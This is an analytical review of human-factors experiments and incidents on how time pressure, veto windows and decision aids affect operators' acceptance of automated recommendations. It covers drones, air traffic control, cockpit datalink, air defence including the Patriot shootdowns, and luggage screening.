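Kenny and Fern's *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories* describes a NASA experiment with a much shorter veto window. Six licensed pilots each flew a simulated drone through busy airspace around Los Angeles. (The paper gives six, but its averages and degrees of freedom fit seven.) The pilots had to follow a route, talk to air traffic control and respond when a collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb or descend.

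Each pilot flew four 45-minute missions, each with a different level of automation. In the first, they changed the altitude of the next point on the route by hand. The second gave them a supposedly quicker altitude control. In the third, a box showed the proposed change, and they could click to accept or reject it. If they did neither within five seconds, the drone made the change. In the fourth, the drone changed altitude automatically, and the pilot could not reject the change.

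| Condition | Average response time | Alerts that pilots responded to | Alerts that pilots complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10.75 seconds | 86% | 74% |
| Quicker altitude control | 12.20 seconds | 74% | 64% |
| Veto after five seconds | 3.45 seconds | 96% | 90% |

Response time and compliance differed significantly, but the share of alerts that pilots responded to did not. Kenny and Fern concluded that some automation would help drone pilots respond fast enough. Pilots are supposed to react to these alerts within five seconds, and a satellite link can add up to two seconds of delay. For comparison, Kenny and Fern cite research in which pilots of crewed aircraft complied with 41% to 59% of alerts.

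However, the times cover different amounts of work. With the veto, a single click ended the measurement, while in the other two conditions the pilot had to enter and confirm a new altitude. The five-second limit also ruled out slow responses in the veto condition. Compliance improved partly because the ready-made change prevented pilots from entering the wrong altitude, which sometimes caused them to fail to comply in the other conditions.

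Higher compliance could also mean that pilots deferred more to the machine, but Kenny and Fern did not design the experiment to detect wrongful acceptance. They planted no bad instructions, and the automatic changes always followed the alerts. Pilots sometimes disregarded an alert because they thought there would be no collision. Unless we know whether they were right, we cannot tell whether higher compliance meant better judgement.

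Pilots with the veto responded to 96% of alerts, so few changes can have gone through without a response. They treated the box much like a request for approval. They had one aircraft to look after, an alert that needed immediate attention and a ready-made answer to click. The operators of the four armed drones, by contrast, had to connect each box with a message that had appeared elsewhere on the screen.

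Kenny and Fern gave every pilot in the veto condition five seconds, and Mitchell and colleagues gave all three of their operators a maximum of 30 seconds. Neither experiment varied the time limit, so neither can show whether a longer one would have helped. Comparing the two would not show this either, because the tasks, the participants and the information they needed were all different.

### How often a planner asks for a decision

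An operator's time for each decision also depends on how soon the next one arrives. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three rates at which an automated planner prompted people to consider a new plan for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. They found that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse.

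In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare and colleagues explain that operators in the earlier experiment could accept, reject or try to modify each plan, and could request a new one at any time. The participants did not have a veto, so the experiment examined frequent requests for approval. It did not measure how often people accepted a wrong plan.

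Its results also suggest that too little cooperation with automation can cause trouble. Operators who worked with the planner performed better and had a lower workload than those who did not. Cummings and colleagues found that people who ignored its prompts and forced rapid replans of their own increased their workload and lowered the fleet's performance. Participants with video game experience tended to cooperate more. About 35% of participants found the planner frustrating. Participants chose how much to cooperate, so cooperation may not have caused the better results. More capable operators may have found the planner easier to use.

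With a veto, each new plan would take effect when its countdown ended, even if the operator was still trying to understand the previous one. A longer countdown would give more time for each plan, but if prompts kept coming at the same rate, several countdowns could run at once.

In a follow-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, operators could change how often they were prompted. Most did, and they tended to favour the same intervals regardless of their starting rate.

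## When pilots and air traffic controllers step in

In Mitchell and colleagues' simulation, a box on the screen alerted drone operators when the computer was about to fire. Air traffic controllers might have had no such prompt under free flight, a system that aviation planners in the United States proposed in the 1990s. Pilots would choose their own routes, altitudes and speeds and use satellite navigation and cockpit displays to keep clear of one another. Controllers would step in only when pilots could not resolve a conflict, when the airspace became too crowded or when safety required it.

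*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examined what this job would involve before anyone had built the system. As in other forms of management by exception, the pilots carry on unless the controller intervenes, but the controller has no single proposal to reject and no countdown. The controller has to work out whether there is a problem, how much time is left and what should happen instead.

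Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is something unexpected in the traffic, such as two aircraft on converging paths. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling the anomaly well, or soon won't be. A controller has no reason to intervene if both crews have seen the problem and are about to turn. A computer can predict that the paths will cross, but predicting what the crews will do about it is much harder.

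Supervisors in other industries have had the same difficulty. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. The supervisors did not know how their own actions would combine with its automatic corrections, and often let faults get worse.

### A radio failure on paper

The participants were four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, an airline pilot with 32 years' and a flight dispatcher with 10. They first read mock pages from future air traffic control handbooks, which set out the proposed rules. The researchers then gathered them around a still picture of a radar display, briefed them as if they were taking over a shift, and introduced a problem. The researchers filmed the group, who had to solve it together, marking aircraft movements on the display and arguing aloud.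 The problems in the wider series of studies were radio failures, turbulence, thunderstorms, a loss of cabin pressure and a request for air-to-air refuelling.

Dekker and Woods set no hard time limit because they wanted the group to explore as many developments as possible, so the study did not create time pressure. Nobody in the group had a working veto either, because there was no running system to stop.

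In the scenario the paper describes in detail, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft starts transmitting the radio-failure code. Its altitude reporting and collision-avoidance equipment may have failed too. The crew reported starting a climb just before going silent, and the aircraft is heading for its airline's home base.

The participants first tried to work out where the aircraft would go. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one of them pointed out that it could be at 37,000 by then. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, and another expected it to continue to its destination and circle there until its scheduled time. The pilot doubted that most crews would make for home base. Somebody suggested asking the airline's dispatchers whether the engine settings showed a climb or a descent, which drew an objection about how much coordination that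 would take.

They then considered their options, starting with the most drastic, one controller's proposal to take charge of all the incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart. Others replied that suddenly taking over so many would cause a scramble, and that five miles might be twice the spacing needed. Making every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance would have swamped a busy controller with messages. Taking over only the aircraft at the front would have left controlled and uncontrolled aircraft in the same airspace, and one controller feared that this could bring them too close together. A general warning seemed of little use because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

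Eventually one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own displays. The group never agreed on when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how much authority to take from the pilots. They ended up with an option that gave the controllers no part in resolving the problem.

### Too early or too late

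Dekker and Woods argue that a controller's options depend on when the controller intervenes. Early on, the controller cannot tell which aircraft the problem will affect, so an intervention has to cover many of them. This slows traffic, adds to the controller's workload and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. Waiting makes it clearer which aircraft are in danger but leaves less time to help them. The controller can then instruct only a few, and has to control those in detail while the aircraft around them carry on as before. By the time the controller has good grounds for intervening, it may be too late to do anything useful.

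A controller can make the right decisions given what they know and still fail to prevent a dangerous encounter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that holding back a whole stream of traffic does 20 units of harm and a dangerous encounter does 100. Even if early intervention always works, it is worthwhile only when the chance of an encounter is at least 20%. If the evidence so far suggests 10%, the controller should wait. Now suppose that the danger becomes certain, and that a late intervention would do little harm but works only one time in four. The controller should try it, even though it will probably fail.

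More time to decide does not solve this problem if the decisive evidence arrives near the end, as it did for the drone operators when commanders withdrew a target shortly before an attack.

Experience may not teach controllers when to step in. Dekker and Woods learned from practitioners that a late intervention often feels like a narrow escape, after which controllers start to step in sooner. But when they step in early, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so they can't tell whether they needed to. They may then gradually go back to waiting longer, until the next narrow escape.

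If the alarm that signals controllers to step in has a low threshold, it sounds before there is enough to act on, but if the threshold is high, the controller takes over a situation that is already going wrong. Dekker and Woods recommend that automation instead continuously show how much effort it needs to keep things on target, so that a supervisor can investigate before the automation reaches its limits.

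*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes an accident in which such information might have helped. An engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 off San Francisco, and the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level as the aircraft slowed. The crew could not easily see this. When they disconnected the autopilot, the force needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

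In one scenario, the controllers also said it would be easier to intervene early by telling aircraft in general where not to go than by telling each one where to go. Dekker and Woods therefore suggest that a future system should let controllers announce that a block of airspace is unavailable. A controller would need less evidence to justify one such message than to justify taking over a whole stream of traffic.

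Dekker and Woods go too far when they conclude that training and experience cannot remove the dilemma. They studied only four controllers, who were using unfamiliar rules, and did not compare them with controllers who had practised under those rules or with a system that required approval. Today's controllers would also find a radio failure difficult. The study explains why the decision is hard but does not estimate how often controllers would step in too late. It suggests that a short deadline is only part of the problem, because these experts could not agree even without a time limit.

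### What pilots prefer when they are busy

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about three ways of working with automation: approval, a veto and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred approval, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preferences shifted towards the veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical.

The shift makes sense for unimportant tasks, because mistakes do little harm and every request for approval is an interruption. Time pressure and a high workload make those interruptions more of a nuisance, but they also make the system's proposals harder to check. If a pilot chooses a veto for the busiest part of a flight, any mistake they miss goes through automatically, and that is when they are most likely to miss one.

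Waiting for an overloaded pilot's approval can be dangerous when an aircraft needs to turn or descend. If the automation is almost always right, letting it act unless the pilot vetoes it may be safer. But the veto then adds little, because the safety comes mainly from the automation.

A survey of pilots' preferences cannot show how well they would perform with what they prefer. Reports of stress cannot show how well people perform either. In the drone experiment *Teammates Instead of Tools*, reported stress was slightly higher with a veto than with approval.

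About 78% of Olson and Sarter's pilots said that automation had surprised them at least once, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. Olson cites a study of pilots of highly automated aircraft in which more than three quarters of the reported problems with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking over by hand. Operators with a veto may also find it easier to stop a system than to reprogram it.

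### Approval in a simulated descent

Olson and Sarter (2001) then tested approval in a flight simulator. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. The experiment concerned datalink, which delivers clearances to the cockpit as digital messages instead of by voice. The automation needed the pilots' consent to act, rather than acting unless they vetoed it. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave them a reason to refuse or intervene.

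An earlier paper on this work, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), divides the conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may be inappropriate because it breaks a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or impossible given the aircraft's current state, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects in carrying out the clearance, or does it in an unexpected way. The experimenters also varied time pressure and compared text displays with graphic ones.

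Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. In his later paper, Olson calls the effect of time pressure significant. This is direct evidence from experienced professionals that hurried operators let more errors through. It also shows that requiring operators to approve an action does not guarantee that they check it.

Pilots did worst on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to the difficulty of predicting what the automation will do. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to look for the changes they expect and may not notice extra changes.

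On some aircraft, for example, selecting a new runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent, because an approach from another direction may need different ones. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the pilot to meet the original limits. The pilot sees the new runway appear, as expected, and may not notice that the limits are gone.

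The students in Skitka's simulation could have caught every wrong instruction by reading the gauges. A pilot who reads a clearance carefully may still not know everything the automation will do with it, and more time would help only if the pilot could use that time to find out.

Olson also reports that pilots became less aware of the aircraft's current state when an automated function loaded clearances straight into the flight computer and autopilot. They were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some were slow to respond or tried to fix an autopilot they thought was faulty. Loading a clearance by hand may have given pilots a reason to read the numbers.

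Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, lists high trust in air traffic control among the factors that contributed to poor detection of errors, which is easy to understand when the error is in a clearance. It also lists low trust in automation, although operators are commonly thought to miss errors because they trust the machine too much. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation knew less about how it behaved, but this is only a guess.

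Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, give some idea of how often pilots miss faulty clearances. They pooled results from simulator studies of rare, unannounced problems, and their list of studies includes Olson and Sarter's. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, provide the counts:

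| Type of faulty clearance | Missed with datalink alone | Missed with datalink and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 153 of 180 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Impossible | 107 of 198 (54%) | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| Total | 260 of 378 (69%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |

(Hooey and colleagues give 38% for the last total, but the counts for the two types add up to 46%.)

With datalink alone, the catch rate was therefore 31%. Impossible clearances were easier to catch because they clash with something obvious, such as the aircraft's current altitude. Inappropriate clearances take more thought to recognise. For example, a clearance to turn onto a taxiway looks normal unless the pilot realises that another aircraft is already on it.

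Overall, pilots missed about as many faulty clearances with a graphic display of the route (64%) as without one (65%). The display may have helped them catch inappropriate clearances, of which they missed 75% with it and 86% without it (p = .06).

The pooled figures do not measure the effect of time pressure. They are also not Olson and Sarter's own detection rates, since 30 pilots flying eight descents each could have supplied at most 240 of the 378 datalink-only observations. Gore and colleagues warn that people in a simulator tend to go along with instructions they might question in a real aircraft, which could inflate the miss rate for inappropriate clearances. This tendency explains less well why pilots also missed more than half of the impossible clearances sent by datalink alone.

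Olson and Sarter did not test a veto, so their experiment cannot show whether requiring a pilot's approval is safer than allowing a veto. Requiring approval stops the automation from acting when the pilot is too busy to respond, but a pilot who responds without noticing the conflict will let the mistake through under either arrangement.

### Displays that report and displays that command

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared two types of decision aid in a simulator. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches in which they encountered icing. Nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, nine had a command display that told them how to respond, and nine had no decision aid.

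The aid was a "smart icing system", which Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe as using the entire aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring in real time how ice affects its performance and control. In the experiment, the aid was sometimes wrong. The experimenters also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began and whether pilots used the autopilot.

Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was particularly great with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

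A pilot with a status display still has to choose a response, and may notice while doing so that the display does not match how the aircraft is handling. With a command display, the pilot can act at once, but checking the command requires working out what condition would justify it and then looking for signs of that condition, which is harder when the condition is unfamiliar.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition may be too strict, because if correct commands help more than correct status reports, a command display that is very rarely wrong could still give better results overall. If correct commands help no more, the status display is the better choice whenever the aid is sometimes wrong.

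The experiment did not directly vary how long pilots had to decide, although the paper's title mentions time pressure. Icing that begins later in an approach may leave less time before landing, but that is not the same as a shorter deadline for the decision. The comparison between displays therefore does not show whether hurried pilots are more likely to follow a wrong command.

The pilots also had no veto, because the aid gave advice and they flew the aircraft. The comparison is still relevant to what a veto prompt should contain, because the boxes in the drone simulation worked much like command displays. They announced an action but left out the one fact the operator needed to check.

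## Air-defence identification and engagement tasks

An air-defence operator watches aircraft approach on a radar display and decides which to shoot down before they come close enough to attack. Each aircraft appears as a track, a symbol that moves across the screen as the radar follows the aircraft. The operator classifies each track as friendly or hostile from several clues, any of which can mislead. A friendly aircraft should answer an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), with the right code, and should keep to an agreed corridor and agreed limits on speed and altitude. An aircraft that tries to jam the radar or attacks friendly troops is probably hostile.

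These clues often conflict. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, give the example of an aircraft that flies too fast and does not answer the challenge but stays inside the safe corridor. Crews of the US Army's Hawk missiles had to weigh such clues themselves. The newer Patriot system could weight and combine the clues, then label the track friendly, hostile or unknown. Operators could override the label, but Chinnis and colleagues thought they usually would not.

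The aircraft's approach sets the decision window, and the operator has to divide that time among all the tracks on the screen.

### A veto over simulated missiles

Chinnis and colleagues built a simulation to find out how an operator and a computer should share this work. Their 24 participants came from schools and universities in northern Virginia and were new to the task. Each completed three two-hour sessions, using a different version of the system each time.

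Tracks took about a minute to travel from the top of the radar screen to the line where the system fired its missiles. The computer used four clues, each of which was right 60% of the time: the aircraft's corridor, altitude, IFF reply and radio frequency. Participants could also use a fifth clue, the side of the screen, which was right 76% of the time because the enemy's airbase lay to the left and the friendly one to the right. They knew where the bases were but had to learn how useful this was from feedback, as a track flashed whenever the outcome was a mistake.

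In the manual version, the system fired only at tracks whose numbers the participant typed. In the override version, the computer labelled every track friendly or hostile and fired at the hostile ones unless the participant typed a track's number to reverse its label. Participants therefore had a real veto, with about a minute to use it. They could also reverse a friendly label, which made the system fire at an aircraft it would otherwise have let pass.

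In the screening version, the computer labelled a track only when at least three of its four clues agreed, and marked the rest as unknown. It still fired by default at tracks labelled hostile, but fired at an unknown track only if the participant typed its number. Chinnis and colleagues also calculated how well the computer would have done alone.

### Fifteen tracks instead of six

A new track appeared every 11 seconds in the quieter sessions, with about six on the screen at once, and every four seconds in the busier sessions, with about 15 on the screen. Each track took about a minute to cross in both, so the nominal decision window did not change, but participants in the busier sessions had an average of four seconds per track instead of 11. As in the simulation with four armed drones, the time pressure came from extra tasks.

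The main analysis covers tracks for which the computer's clues were split two against two. The computer had no basis for labelling these tracks, and in the override version it picked a label at random. The best response was to go by the side of the screen. The table shows how often the outcome matched that response.

| Version | Quieter sessions | Busier sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
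| Override (veto) | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Computer alone | 50% | 50% |

Participants with the veto did worse in the busier sessions (p = .026), although Chinnis and colleagues acknowledge that this result would not be significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. It is still much better evidence about workload and vetoes than the drone simulation provides, because all 24 participants used the veto at both speeds, whereas only three of the drone operators had one.

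The scores also give some idea of how often participants used the veto well. About half of the random labels matched the side of the screen, so a participant who never intervened would have scored about 50%. Scores could exceed that only if participants reversed bad labels more often than good ones. The difference between those two rates was about 43 percentage points in the quieter sessions and 29 in the busier ones. If participants never reversed a good label, they reversed about 43% of the bad ones when they had more time and 29% when they had less.

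Chinnis and colleagues do not give the two rates separately, so readers cannot tell whether busy participants became worse at recognising bad labels or just more reluctant to intervene. The practical effect was also modest, with the expected share of correct identifications on these ambiguous tracks falling from about 61% to 58%, because even the side of the screen was a correct guide only 76% of the time.

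Performance fell by seven points in the veto version and by 13 in the manual version, where the computer provided no labels for participants to follow. The fall in the veto version therefore doesn't show that time pressure increased automation bias, and overload could explain both falls. However, the manual version required more typing, because participants had to enter the number of every aircraft they wanted to shoot down. Half of the aircraft were hostile, which meant entering about one number every eight seconds in the busier sessions. In those sessions, the difference between the veto and manual versions was not significant (p = .284).

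### Sorting the tracks for the operator

Participants with the screening version did about as well in the busier sessions as in the quieter ones. The computer's sorting made up for most of the time lost to the extra traffic. Its clues split evenly on about 35% of tracks, so an unknown track appeared only about every 12 seconds in the busier sessions, close to the quieter sessions' pace of one track of any kind every 11 seconds.

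In the busier sessions, the screening version was clearly better than the manual one (p = .005). Its advantage over the veto version was less certain (p = .074). Chinnis and colleagues conclude that a computer should direct the operator's attention to the cases it cannot classify, instead of classifying everything and leaving the operator to look for mistakes.

However, their comparison covers only the tracks that the screening version marked as unknown. Participants also needed to check tracks on which three of the computer's clues pointed one way while the fourth clue and the side of the screen pointed the other. After one of the three has cancelled out the fourth, two clues remain against the side of the screen, and the odds that the side of the screen is right are

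(0.76 / 0.24) ÷ (0.60 / 0.40)² ≈ 1.4 : 1.

The computer's label was therefore wrong about 58% of the time on these tracks, which made up about a fifth of the total. The screening version gave them an ordinary label because it marked tracks as unknown only when its own clues conflicted, and here the problem was a clue it lacked. A participant who had learned to look only at the unknowns would have let all these labels stand. Chinnis and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

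The simulation also made the human contribution unusually valuable. The computer alone would have classified about 65% of all tracks correctly, while a person judging tracks only by their side of the screen would have got 76% right. Operators of a more accurate system would have less reason to intervene. The payments were also unrealistic, since participants earned six cents for each correct identification and lost no more for shooting down a friend than for missing an enemy.

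### Wrong identifications and wrong recommendations

Other experiments have tested how the form of an aid's advice affects people when the advice is wrong. Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave participants an aircraft identification task and an aid that provided status information, a recommendation or both. Wrong advice hurt performance most among participants who had only a recommendation. Pilots in the later icing study showed a similar pattern.

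Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a targeting task in which participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. When the automated aid was right 80% of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended a match than if it only organised the information. When it was right only 60% of the time, mistakes by either kind of aid reduced accuracy. Participants worked under a time limit, but the experiment compared types and reliabilities of aid, so it does not show how a shorter limit would have affected them.

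Infantry soldiers have a similar identification problem. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) describes aids that let a soldier send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target. A reply identifies the target as a friend, but a target that doesn't reply could be an enemy or a friend whose equipment is missing or broken. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that people relied on such an aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

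Most of this research used volunteers in a laboratory, but *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) tested 12 military police soldiers in live-fire exercises. Their goggles reduced their vision to different degrees, and the reliability of their identification aid also varied. Neither factor significantly changed how many enemy targets they missed, though with only 12 soldiers a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The aid could not fire the rifle, so the soldiers had no automated shot to veto.

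### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people would change a judgement about a target when a robot disagreed. In their first experiment, 135 students each did 12 trials of a simulated drone mission with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected onto a screen.

In each trial, the students saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot then gave an opinion, disagreeing with the student half the time regardless of who was right. The student could change the answer and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

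Students changed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed with it and kept it 99% of the time when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but their final answers were right in only 54% of the trials where the robot disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no difference.

The second experiment used 423 adults online and three virtual robots. People changed their answer after 67% of disagreements with the robots. The rate was 65% for a plain machine that displayed its response in a text box and 68% for the humanoid, so a humanlike appearance explains little of the effect.

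Holbrook and colleagues report that accuracy in the second experiment fell from 65% to 41% when the robot disagreed. They also found that people were more willing to change wrong answers than right ones. At these rates of switching, that should have left at least 45% of answers correct, not 41%. The results are consistent only if participants' first answers were more accurate than average in the trials where the robot disagreed.

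Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the task difficult by showing each photograph for only 650 milliseconds, since people who felt certain would have had no reason to listen to the robot. But everybody had the same viewing time and unlimited time to answer, so the experiments provide no evidence about whether less time makes people defer more.

When there was a disagreement in the first experiment, students' initial confidence averaged 49% in the answers they then changed and 66% in those they kept. A shorter viewing time might reduce confidence and so increase acceptance, but testing this would require comparing several viewing times.

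"Overtrust" fairly describes the outcome, since the robot was guessing, but it is less clear that the participants behaved unreasonably. If a student who was right 72% of the time believed that the robot was right 80% of the time, the odds would favour the robot by about 1.6 to 1 when they disagreed.

The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have noticed how often it disagreed with them. But six disagreements in 12 trials were weak evidence that the robot was guessing. Two independent judges with these accuracies would disagree in about 37% of trials, and about a quarter of the time they would disagree in at least six out of 12. Participants also never learned which answers were right. Those in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of five and their own 2.9.

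The robot could not fire, so the student had no action to veto. If the student had not changed the identification, the robot repeated its disagreement before the student chose whether to fire. This made it more like an insistent colleague than a label on a radar screen. The participants were not trained operators, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to resemble real military targeting. Their results show that people can be very willing to abandon an uncertain judgement, even when a task presents the stakes as life and death.

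### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing all three people aboard. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the shootdowns to show how an army's rules and training can encourage operators to defer to a machine. Cummings wrote in 2004 that the operators had about ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, which could support an explanation based on time pressure.

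Patriot operators have a veto only in automatic mode, when the system fires at tracks that meet set criteria unless the operator halts the engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks the threats, but the operator has to order the engagement. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track, so "a ten-second veto" cannot be the right description of those incidents.

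The ten-second figure is also doubtful for at least one of the shootdowns. The British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. More time might therefore have prevented the shootdown even if the crew had done no checking of their own.

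The misclassification came before any decision about whether to fire. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and blamed a series of human and machine failures. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found that the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission. If a display is misleading, more time may not help the crew find the error.

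Training also made the crews less likely to question what they saw. Critics complained that it relied on rote drills instead of practice in making difficult judgements. Kahn and colleagues describe a culture in which operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged that trust. The Army also preferred the automatic mode because it was fast. That makes sense against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision, but the same habits are dangerous when the supposed missile may be a friendly aircraft.

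John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, put much of the blame on misclassification problems that the Army knew about but had not corrected, and on crews with too little expertise to supervise the system. Nearly twenty years earlier, he had been a technical reviewer of the report by Chinnis and colleagues, whose conversations with Patriot personnel turned up complaints about bored operators and a lack of confidence in the fully automated system. Critics after 2003 instead found excessive trust, so operators' attitudes to the system may have varied a good deal between units or over time.

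Automation bias may well have contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, but investigators cannot tell from these cases how much a short decision window added to it. The crews faced the misclassification, the displays, the deadline and the effects of their training together, and nobody can observe what they would have done if only the deadline had been different. Investigators also begin with cases that went wrong, so to estimate how often crews catch wrong identifications, they would need to know how many others crews had stopped under similar deadlines.

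Pressure can also lead people to disregard a machine that is right, as an earlier disaster shows. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had been warned of a possible attack. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The Navy had trained its crews to rely on their own judgement more than the Army had trained its crews to do so.

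## Luggage and medical image screening under shorter time limits

In image screening experiments, a participant looks at a picture, such as an X-ray of a suitcase, and decides whether it contains a weapon, sometimes with a verdict from an automated aid. The researchers know the right answer. They can also halve the time limit while keeping the task the same, which investigators of the Patriot shootdowns could not do.

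Without an aid, people who have less time search faster and make more mistakes. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (2026) reviews experiments with X-rays, shapes and letters, and finds this pattern consistently. A good aid might make up for the lost accuracy, but hurried people might also accept more of the aid's errors. Both could happen in the same experiment.

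### Hurried people and a highly reliable aid

Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that time pressure could improve the combined performance of a person and an aid. According to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), people with enough time tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid, and the pair did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people complied more, and the pair did as well as the aid alone or better. The aid only gave a diagnosis, so participants had no veto.

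A person who overrules a more accurate aid usually turns a right answer into a wrong one. A deadline that leaves no time to form a contrary opinion prevents most of these mistakes. It also prevents useful corrections, but there are fewer of those, so a shorter time limit can improve overall accuracy.

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied both the aid's reliability and the time pressure in a simulated drone search for targets. Hurried participants depended on the aid more. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure worsened them when the aid was less reliable. Some of that harm may have come from hurried participants seeing less, whether or not they followed the aid.

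Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might get people to make more use of good automation. That would be an odd remedy for operators whose job is to catch mistakes. If the aid is better than the operator, letting it decide alone should give about the same accuracy as hurrying the operator. The operator's checks are most valuable when the aid is often wrong, and hurrying the operator then does harm.

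Operators can also keep complying with an aid after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students did two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who worked under time pressure in the first session did just as well in the second, with or without time pressure. They kept complying even when they had more time to overrule the aid. This was sensible because the aid was so accurate. But an operator who learns during a busy period to approve proposals with little scrutiny may keep doing so in a quiet one, and allowing more time for decisions would then achieve little.

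Tunstall and Rice varied how hard the target was to spot and found that the benefit of time pressure was smaller for easy targets. A person with enough time can usually find an easy target without help, so they gain less by deferring to the aid. A quick look would also have caught the aid's mistakes on easy targets.

### An X-ray seen through a small window

Agreement with an aid does not show whether a person checked its verdict. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured checking directly. The participants, all novices, each judged 240 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. Participants could then use the mouse to move a small window over it, revealing about 6% of the image at a time. Each part turned grey again when the window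 moved on. The program recorded how much of the image the participant uncovered before answering.

One group had ten seconds for each image and the other had five. Everyone had an aid for only half of the images. The aid showed its verdict first as a green or red circle, then as a frame of the same colour around the image during the search. The verdict applied to the whole bag and did not show where a weapon might be.

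If a participant did not answer in time, the program recorded "no threat", regardless of the aid's verdict. Participants therefore did not have a veto, because not answering overruled a red verdict.

The aid was right 85% of the time, and Rieger and colleagues set it up so that most of its errors were false alarms, as designers of real safety systems tend to do. In each block of 60 images, it wrongly flagged eight harmless bags and missed one weapon. A red verdict was right 78% of the time and a green one 96% of the time, so participants had good reason to relax more after a green verdict. Each participant saw only two wrong green verdicts in the whole experiment, too few to show how often hurried people accept a false all-clear.

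Participants answered 90.4% correctly with the longer limit and 83.7% with the shorter one. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. The miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.0. The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3% with it and 88.3% without it. The group with the shorter limit showed no significant sign of relying on the aid more than the other group did.

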